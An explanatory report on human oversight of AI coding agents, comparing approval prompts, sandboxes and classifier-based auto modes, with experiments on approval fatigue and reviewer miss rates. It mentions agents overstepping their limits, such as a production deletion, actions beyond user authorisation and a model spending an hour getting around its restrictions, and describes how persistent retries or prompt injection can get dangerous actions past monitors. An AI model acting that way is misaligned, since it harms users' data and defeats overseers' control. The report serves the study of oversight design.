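OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits which files a command can change and keeps network access off. An approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for approval. OpenAI offers three common policies: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask.

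Under the default middle policy, Codex could do most of the test-fixing job without asking for approval. It would stop before uploading the branch and before opening the pull request, because both need the network. Claude Code would stop five times in Manual mode and not at all in auto mode. These counts assume that the tests don't need the network and that the user hasn't added any rules.

| Setting | Approvals by a person | Reviews by a model |
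|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0 | 4 |
| Codex, default | 2 | 0 |
| Codex, automatic review | 0 | 2 |

Under all four settings, a colleague can still review the pull request before anyone merges it.

Codex's recommended starting setting also depends on how easily someone could undo the agent's edits. It recommends write access for folders with version control and read-only mode for folders without it.

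Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to a connected app, provided the tool's developer has labelled it as destructive. The PocketOS deletion seems to have been an ordinary request to the cloud provider, and might well have had no such label. Codex's default sandbox would have been better protection, because the request couldn't have left the machine without approval.

### How auto mode decides

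According to Anthropic, auto mode handles an action in this order:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything.
2. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. There are exceptions for sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, and the user gets a prompt the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the folder.
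3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and can try something safer.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans toward blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second, slower check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain hostile instructions.

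This means the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from releasing to production, mass-deleting cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also enforces a human checkpoint by blocking the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

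An agent that can't merge an unapproved pull request might still push the same code directly to the main branch. The default blocks included such pushes in March, but by November Anthropic allowed pushes to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one. Teams that depend on pull request reviews should turn on branch protection on the server, which applies whether or not the classifier blocks the push.

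Users can also set a checkpoint in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployment until that person lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction may be lost if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written blocking rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

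The return to manual prompts is meant as a safety net, not a regular checkpoint. In Anthropic's test on its employees' tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before reaching 20 blocks, while a typical session has around 40 actions. Real blocks tend to come in clusters, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's server will repeatedly block calls to it. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one block.

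Auto mode also removes some checkpoints unrelated to permission, because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February finding that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it dates from when Manual mode was the default, so the balance may be different now.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode as a research preview. Auto mode started on the Team plan, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away.

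Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan in the week of May 18. Two weeks later, people using Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services could switch it on (Anthropic, 2026). On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Enterprise plans kept Manual as the starting mode for longer, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed it in late September. On September 28, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Administrators can turn it off or choose another default. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

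Auto mode began rolling out to most of the other Claude apps in late October, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

For about two weeks, some scripted runs started in auto mode by default, but since October 16 they have started in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. Because there may be nobody to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or provided another way to approve it.

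### When nobody answers

When Anthropic launched auto mode, a scripted run ended after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, because nobody was there to ask. Anthropic has since changed this so that the agent keeps working, though blocked actions still don't run.

The new rule is more convenient, because one misunderstanding no longer ruins a night's work. It also gives a persistent agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If the classifier misses one in ten attempts, an agent that tries three different ways has about a 27% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tries 20 has about an 88% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true numbers could be much lower or higher. Some agents do keep trying, as the internal OpenAI model did when it spent an hour getting around its restrictions.

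Claude Code has a similar rule for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, Claude Code blocks the deletion and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, it blocks further deletions of this kind without prompting.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stricter rule, under which Codex ends the turn after its automatic reviewer denies three requests in a row or ten of the last 50. If the reviewer denied every fifth request, Codex would end the turn at the 50th, while Claude Code, with the same pattern of blocks, would start asking the user at the 100th. If the reviewer denied every tenth request, Codex would never reach its limit, and Claude Code would start asking the user at the 200th.

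The comparison is inexact because the two reviewers check different actions. Codex's reviewer only checks requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's classifier also checks many ordinary shell commands, so it may reach its 100th review much sooner in the same job.

Neither company explains why it chose these numbers. Anthropic calls its limits a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing for something the user wouldn't want. That is a good reason to have some limit, but it doesn't show that three is better than five.

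### Limits that only end or test the run

Many other limits stop the agent, or part of its work, without triggering a human review. The table compares limits in Claude Code and Codex with those in LangGraph and OpenAI's research models.

| Limit | What happens at the limit | Does a person step in? |
|---|---|---|
| A pause for approval in LangGraph | The agent waits, indefinitely if necessary | Yes |
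| 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total in Claude Code, with a user present | Approval prompts return | Yes |
| The same number of blocks in a scripted run | The agent continues without the blocked action | No |
| 3 denials in a row or 10 in 50 reviews in Codex | The turn ends | Only if someone is there to restart it |
| 2 minutes to approve deleting a critical folder in Claude Code | Claude Code refuses and the agent continues | Only if they answer in time |
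| 30 minutes, by default, for a background command in an unattended Claude Code session | The command stops and the agent gets a notice | No |
| The condition in Claude Code's goal command | A second model tests the result and may send the agent back to work | No |
| A cap on tool calls in OpenAI's research models | The agent can't make any more calls | No |

The 30-minute limit applies to each command separately, so an agent can start another command and keep working all night. Anthropic introduced the limit for every session on September 29 and restricted it to unattended sessions three days later. The limit seems intended to end stuck processes.

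Spending limits are a blunt way to control an agent. Bun's translation cost about $15,000 a day, so a $1,000 limit would have stopped it after about an hour and a half, whether or not it was going well. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because nine seconds of work costs very little. A usage limit may only pause a run, because Claude Code has a retry mode for unattended work that can wait for the limit to reset and then continue.

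Plan approval and final review both involve a person, and neither depends on how long the agent has been running. In Claude Code's plan mode, the user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve the plan but review each edit, or ask for more planning. Someone who chooses the first option may not see the agent's work again until it has finished. Anthropic justifies letting the agent edit project files freely on the grounds that a person can review the edits later through version control.

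### No agreed interval

No widely supported rule sets how many minutes or steps an agent should run before a person checks it. The survey finding that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps describes practice in 2025, not a recommended limit, and OpenAI's 30-minute targets apply only once something seems wrong.

Claude's desktop app has one of the few limits that count an agent's activity and then require human input. A coding session can send only a set number of messages to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type again. On November 9, Anthropic raised that number from 10 to 20 without giving a reason in its release notes. The lack of explanation suggests that there wasn't good evidence for the original limit, and that it is probably an ordinary product setting the company adjusts when users find it annoying.

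In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) proposes measuring the average time between interventions but sets no target. A target would be hard to defend, since an average of two hours could mean that the agent rarely needs help or that nobody checks it more often. Osmani also suggests tracking how much work has to be redone and how many defects get through, which would help distinguish the two cases.

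Osmani would rather set limits for each run. Before it starts, someone should write down the goal, the permitted tools, a measurable stopping condition, a budget, and who to involve if something goes wrong. How much freedom the agent should have then depends on how soon the team would notice a mistake, how cleanly it could undo it, and what would prove that the work was right. By this standard, an agent that restructures a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback can have more freedom than one that writes documentation nobody can check against a reliable source. This is his professional judgement, and he hasn't tested it against a fixed interval.

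Large deployments can also send only the unusual cases to people. When monitoring software at OpenAI flags something odd that Codex did, an AI agent reviews the logs and sends its analysis to the security team.

### Staged autonomy

Much of the guidance addresses when an agent has performed well enough to be checked less, rather than how often to check it. GitLab, which sells a platform for building software, describes three stages. In the first, the agent makes suggestions and a person carries them out. In the second, the agent does the work, but a person approves it. In the third, the agent acts alone within set limits, and people handle the exceptions. Different parts of one job can be at different stages, so a support agent might look up orders alone but still need approval for refunds.

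GitLab tells teams to set an explicit success threshold, such as an accuracy rate over enough cases, before they move a step to the next stage. It sensibly gives no figure, because the right threshold for tagging support tickets would be far too low for issuing refunds. But "enough cases" can mean hundreds. If an agent handles 20 refunds without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 refunds in a row with no mistakes, which would take about 60 working days at five refunds a day.

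The threshold is also reliable only if reviewers check the agent's work. GitLab suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, and it separately warns about people who approve everything out of habit. It considers a checkpoint that nobody really uses worse than none, because it creates false confidence. Habitual approval can also make the acceptance rate misleading. If reviewers approve 98% of refunds without reading them, the agent will appear to have a 98% success rate, and the team will promote it on that basis. A team could avoid this by having a second person examine a random sample of the approved cases.

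Once an agent has passed the threshold, GitLab wants teams to review regularly why it doesn't have more autonomy yet. This helps a team that keeps every approval because nobody dares to remove one. It is less useful when mistakes take months to appear, as they do for the insurance team in the survey by Pan and colleagues. GitLab also sells software for running agents, so it has an interest in customers using more of them.

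GitLab cites an unnamed company that introduced AI code review. Engineers quickly stopped trusting the first version because it was noisy and sometimes wrong. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, expanded their use when they caught problems people had missed, and eventually let an agent attempt the fixes before a person validated the final result. The story is plausible, and the gradual approach probably helped, but the better tools may have mattered more. GitLab gives no error rates before or after any of these changes.

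Staged autonomy also gives little guidance on what to do when the model changes. If a team spends three months establishing that an agent is reliable and then switches to a new model, it has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Returning to the stage where the agent only makes suggestions would be very slow, because companies release models so often. A more practical approach would be to rerun past cases through the new model and go back to human approval for a shorter period, especially for actions that are hard to undo.

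### What public bodies ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can't do, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A company would have trouble meeting this last requirement if its oversight consisted of an employee clicking "approve" 300 times a day.

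Article 14's most specific rule is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't set an interval between human checks or require approval for every action. Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 won't apply to them unless a company uses them for a high-risk purpose.

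These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, Singapore asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as the main examples. It also asks them to keep checking whether their human oversight works, because reviewers can come to rely on the agent too much. The more careful teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly placed approvals at critical steps. Like the EU, Singapore lets organisations decide how many minutes or steps an agent can run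 without a human check.

### Whether to require approval for every action

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve everything an agent does. It argued in its February study that such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that it matters more whether people can notice problems and intervene. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. It takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and think harder about plans.

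The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Someone who sees 100 prompts a day and refuses three may be preventing three serious mistakes or three trivial ones. The plans aren't a fair comparison either, because a plan contains many decisions and gives the user much more to disagree with than a command to run the tests. Anthropic's controlled test supports its case more directly, because people missed most of the dangerous commands they saw.

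Human checkpoints slow work down, though it is uncertain by how much. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. But early adopters may already have been more productive, and more pull requests don't always mean more useful work. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this result, since it earns more when customers run its agents for longer.

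In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. An agent that writes and runs its own code can turn a small error into a chain of actions, and its human-like fluency can lead people to trust it more than they should. They oppose developing agents that can write and run code beyond any limits people have set, which they call "fully autonomous", but support partially autonomous agents as long as people keep meaningful control.

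One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and realised it was wrong. The example is a good argument for human judgement, but those people had independent information to compare with the alarm and a strong reason to examine it. A developer who sees the text of one shell command, after answering 40 approval prompts that afternoon, often has neither.

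The two positions differ more in tone than in substance. Both could accept a rule that a person must approve irreversible actions, since Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every file edit and Anthropic doesn't defend agents without limits. Auto mode already comes close to this rule for the actions on its block list. For example, to clear a block on overwriting a branch's history, the user has to name both the action and the branch rather than give a general "go ahead".

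They would probably still disagree about how to enforce such a rule. In auto mode, a model classifies whether an action is dangerous and whether the user approved it. Anthropic found that when the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anyone who agrees with Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably want the most damaging actions to depend on a simpler control, such as an access token that can't delete live data or a server that rejects a change until a named person has signed off.

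## Controlled tests: whether approval prompts catch dangerous actions

Anthropic's case against requiring approval for every action rests largely on one experiment, which it published in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

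The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
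| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. On these figures, a team that kept manual prompts alongside auto mode would answer a great many prompts to raise the share of dangerous commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

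With this many people, chance could easily move the 13.6% by two percentage points, but not by much more. The 89% is less certain, because a classifier will usually judge the same command the same way each time. If the study used only ten different commands and showed each to about 105 testers, a classifier that missed one of the ten would score about 90%, but that score would rest on only ten independent cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in these sessions. Without that number, a high catch rate could partly reflect too much blocking, since a reviewer who blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands.

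### The effect of repetition

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Engineers call the testers' decline approval fatigue. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too, and stops reading the prompts.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the result, though. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept up their early rate, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053 instead of 143. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore help a little, but most would probably still approve a dangerous command.

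Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts than someone who reads them, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

### What approval rates show

Because most commands are harmless, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weak evidence that people don't read them. Anthropic's earlier post on how auto mode works put the rate at 93%. The newsletter Resilient Cyber concluded from that figure that approving each action isn't a reliable primary safeguard, which may well be right but doesn't follow from the approval rate.

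OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex approves around 99% of the requests it sees, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer is bored. The important measure is how many of the dangerous prompts people refuse, which can be counted only if someone knows which prompts were dangerous.

The 3% of prompts that people refuse are also a poor measure of danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Many refusals are probably corrections to the agent's approach rather than responses to danger.

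This may also help explain why people reject 39% of plans. A plan describes the direction of the work, which is what developers most often want to correct. It's written in ordinary language and usually arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the job and can change the plan with little effort. A prompt for one shell command often arrives after the user has moved on to something else.

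The 39% shows that people read enough of the plans to disagree with them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. The experiment didn't test this, because it changed single prompts and not plans. A user who argues about the choice of database could still miss a later line about clearing out the old one.

A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed, so users had no chance to refuse an action. For these users, auto mode does not replace any review.

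### How people say they handle prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then asked 107 others how they deal with permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

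These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result. If the 48% really did read every request and recognised clearly dangerous commands, people should catch about half of those commands. The discrepancy probably arises partly because practitioners overestimate how carefully they read, and partly because the paid testers were less careful than practitioners are at work.

In the same survey, 77% also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, a dangerous command should get more attention than the average prompt, and the 97% approval rate would overstate how careless people are. But someone who has stopped reading the prompts won't notice that a command needs more care.

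Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 67% among other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password file may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved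 more without close review, and they were no more likely to have other safeguards.

### Reasons to expect better from real reviewers

The testers weren't working on their own code, and a deleted folder would have been the vendor's problem. Some of the approvals counted as misses may have come from testers who understood the command and approved it because they were in a test environment. This is often sensible, and 82% of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

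The testers also didn't know the project. Unlike an engineer who has worked with a database for three years, a tester who first saw the project that morning may not know which tables matter. Paid testers have a reason to finish quickly, too.

On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. A developer working unobserved might do even worse than 13.6%.

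Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed best in it. The company hired a vendor to record the results, and the counts are detailed enough to check against one another. But it published them in a product announcement rather than in a paper with the full list of commands. Willison, who has often criticised AI-based safeguards, found the main result easy to believe. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

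The experiment's most important limit is that it tested habitual review, where prompts keep coming, and not what people can do when they know that one decision matters. Someone who has to type the name of a live database before deleting it faces an unusual request. The 13.6% is strong evidence against relying on prompts for every action, but weak evidence about how well a rare approval works before an irreversible action.

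Even careful reading can miss a dangerous command, because the text doesn't always show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program, which can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another, depending on the project's files. The paper tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, only one of which was dangerous. Approvers that relied on the text blocked the dangerous and harmless versions alike. When they could use the command's observed effects, they were better at both blocking the dangerous versions and allowing the harmless ones. The test didn't include human reviewers, but a person who sees only the same text would also have to guess which version is dangerous.

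### Independent experiments with human reviewers

Three smaller experiments from outside the AI companies suggest that people catch more dangerous actions when approval prompts are few and easy to understand, but that they still miss many.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated personal assistant for a day of emails, travel and payments. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the job, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

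The 34 people who had to approve each action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones, but the rate varied widely by action. Most (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. Excluding the phone call, the refusal rate was about 68%.

This result is far better than 13.6%, but the task was easier. The prompts needed no technical knowledge, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third concerned something the user hadn't asked for, and people look harder when they keep finding such things. The two tests also aren't quite the same, because someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it.

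In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. This is how many companies hope to use human reviewers. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with about 8 in the first group, but they refused only 54% of the unrequested actions. Removing the routine prompts gave them more time for the rest without making them any stricter. (A day of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone, so the benefit could be larger over a working week.)

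A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, rather than "allow" or "never", and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, the worst result of the three. Yan's experiment compares whole designs, so it can't show why, but it suggests that an "ask" rule offers weak protection if the person tends to say yes.

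*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which 22 people supervised a web agent on sites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. They watched recordings of the agent and could stop it. When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined what it was doing. Otherwise, they mostly accepted its choices unless something unexpected happened. Compared with using the sites alone, they fell for the tricks less often or equally often in 14 of 16 tasks, but they noticed fewer of them because they looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected. The study is small and didn't measure whether the confirmations caught mistakes, but its results fit the idea that people pay attention to rare requests at important moments.

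Reviewing the finished work isn't a dependable substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

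Participants were also usually confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. Time spent was a much better guide than confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

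A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. Immediately after a task in which the agent's code failed the checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one problem-free task came between the failure and the next defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small, and those 11 tasks came from only six people. If the pattern holds, reviewers will be least alert after a long series of good results, which is also when most teams would consider reducing their checks.

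| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with Python skills | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% |

In all three experiments, people missed a large share of the problems they were supposed to catch. The percentages can't be used to rank the three kinds of review, though, because the problems differed so much in difficulty.

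### What auto mode misses

The 11% miss rate in the August experiment applies to commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases from inside the company in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Cases that nobody noticed are missing, and they may be harder for a classifier too. The test also can't compare auto mode with people, because people had already caught every case in it. The fall from 17% to 11% isn't evidence of improvement, because the two tests used different commands.

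Auto mode could miss fewer dangerous actions if it interrupted the agent more. Its quick first check missed about 7% of the 52 cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding the slower second check reduced these false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In a session with 40 actions, the first check alone would wrongly block three or four, while both checks together would wrongly block about one every six sessions. Anthropic chose to use both checks so that people would leave auto mode switched on. That is a reasonable default, but a company running agents on critical systems might prefer the extra interruptions.

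Anthropic wrote in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In its August announcement, Anthropic said auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure, but it was comparing auto mode with what typical users do.

One of those measures comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

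Users chose whether to use auto mode, so those who did may have been more experienced or had safer projects. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur in about 6 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. The comparison is reassuring because it involves real projects with real consequences, but it's much weaker evidence than the experiment.

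### Tests against deliberate attacks

An agent can also do damage because someone has tricked it. Anthropic paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode against this risk. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. In response, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so it didn't come only from fixing known examples. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

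Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permissions bypassed. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average even without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much auto mode's classifier helps.

The same evaluation provides better evidence for automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's competing product. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and about 6% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and had a strong interest in publishing it, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

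Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he believed the claims about prompt injection. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. This is compatible with the Trajectory Labs result, since a fixed set of attacks can't include ones nobody has thought of yet. Even if no attack in such a test succeeds, someone who keeps looking may find one that does.

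Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone took control of them. Resilient Cyber recommends both fixed limits and classifiers, because sandboxes fail too, especially when people set them up badly.

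## Reliability calculations: how far apart checkpoints should be

A team that limits what its agent can damage still has to decide how long to let it run between human checkpoints. No interval is widely supported, but a team can estimate its own from how often its agent fails. METR's time horizons are the best-known data on agent failure rates, and people also use them to argue that agents get less autonomy than they could handle.

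### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at a time when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had horizons of around 110 minutes.

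Later models went much further. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, but warned that its task suite can't reliably measure anything longer.

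To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model can't do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the data puts only a loose upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Twelve hours is therefore about the highest value a team could plan with, and it may easily be off by a factor of two.

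The human times add more uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in these times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changes in this reanalysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. Horizon estimates also changed when METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, rising by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5.

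METR published its next round of evaluations in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The calculations below use horizons from the older suites, which consist mainly of programming tasks that software can score.

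### Whether people give agents too little autonomy

In its February study, Anthropic argued that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". It contrasted Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, but warned that the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the first is a task length and the second is a run time.

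Converting the turn lengths and the horizon to the same unit removes most of the gap between them. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 worked four times as fast as a person, a task at its 50% horizon would take it about 72 minutes. The longest turns would then be a little over half as long as the horizon, rather than a seventh.

The comparison also depends on the success rate a company needs. At 80% success, The Decoder reports a horizon of only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about 7 minutes of run time at the same speed. By that standard, the longest turns in Claude Code were already far too long, while the median turn of 45 seconds was well within the limit. But a short turn doesn't show that anyone limited the agent, since the user may only have wanted a small change.

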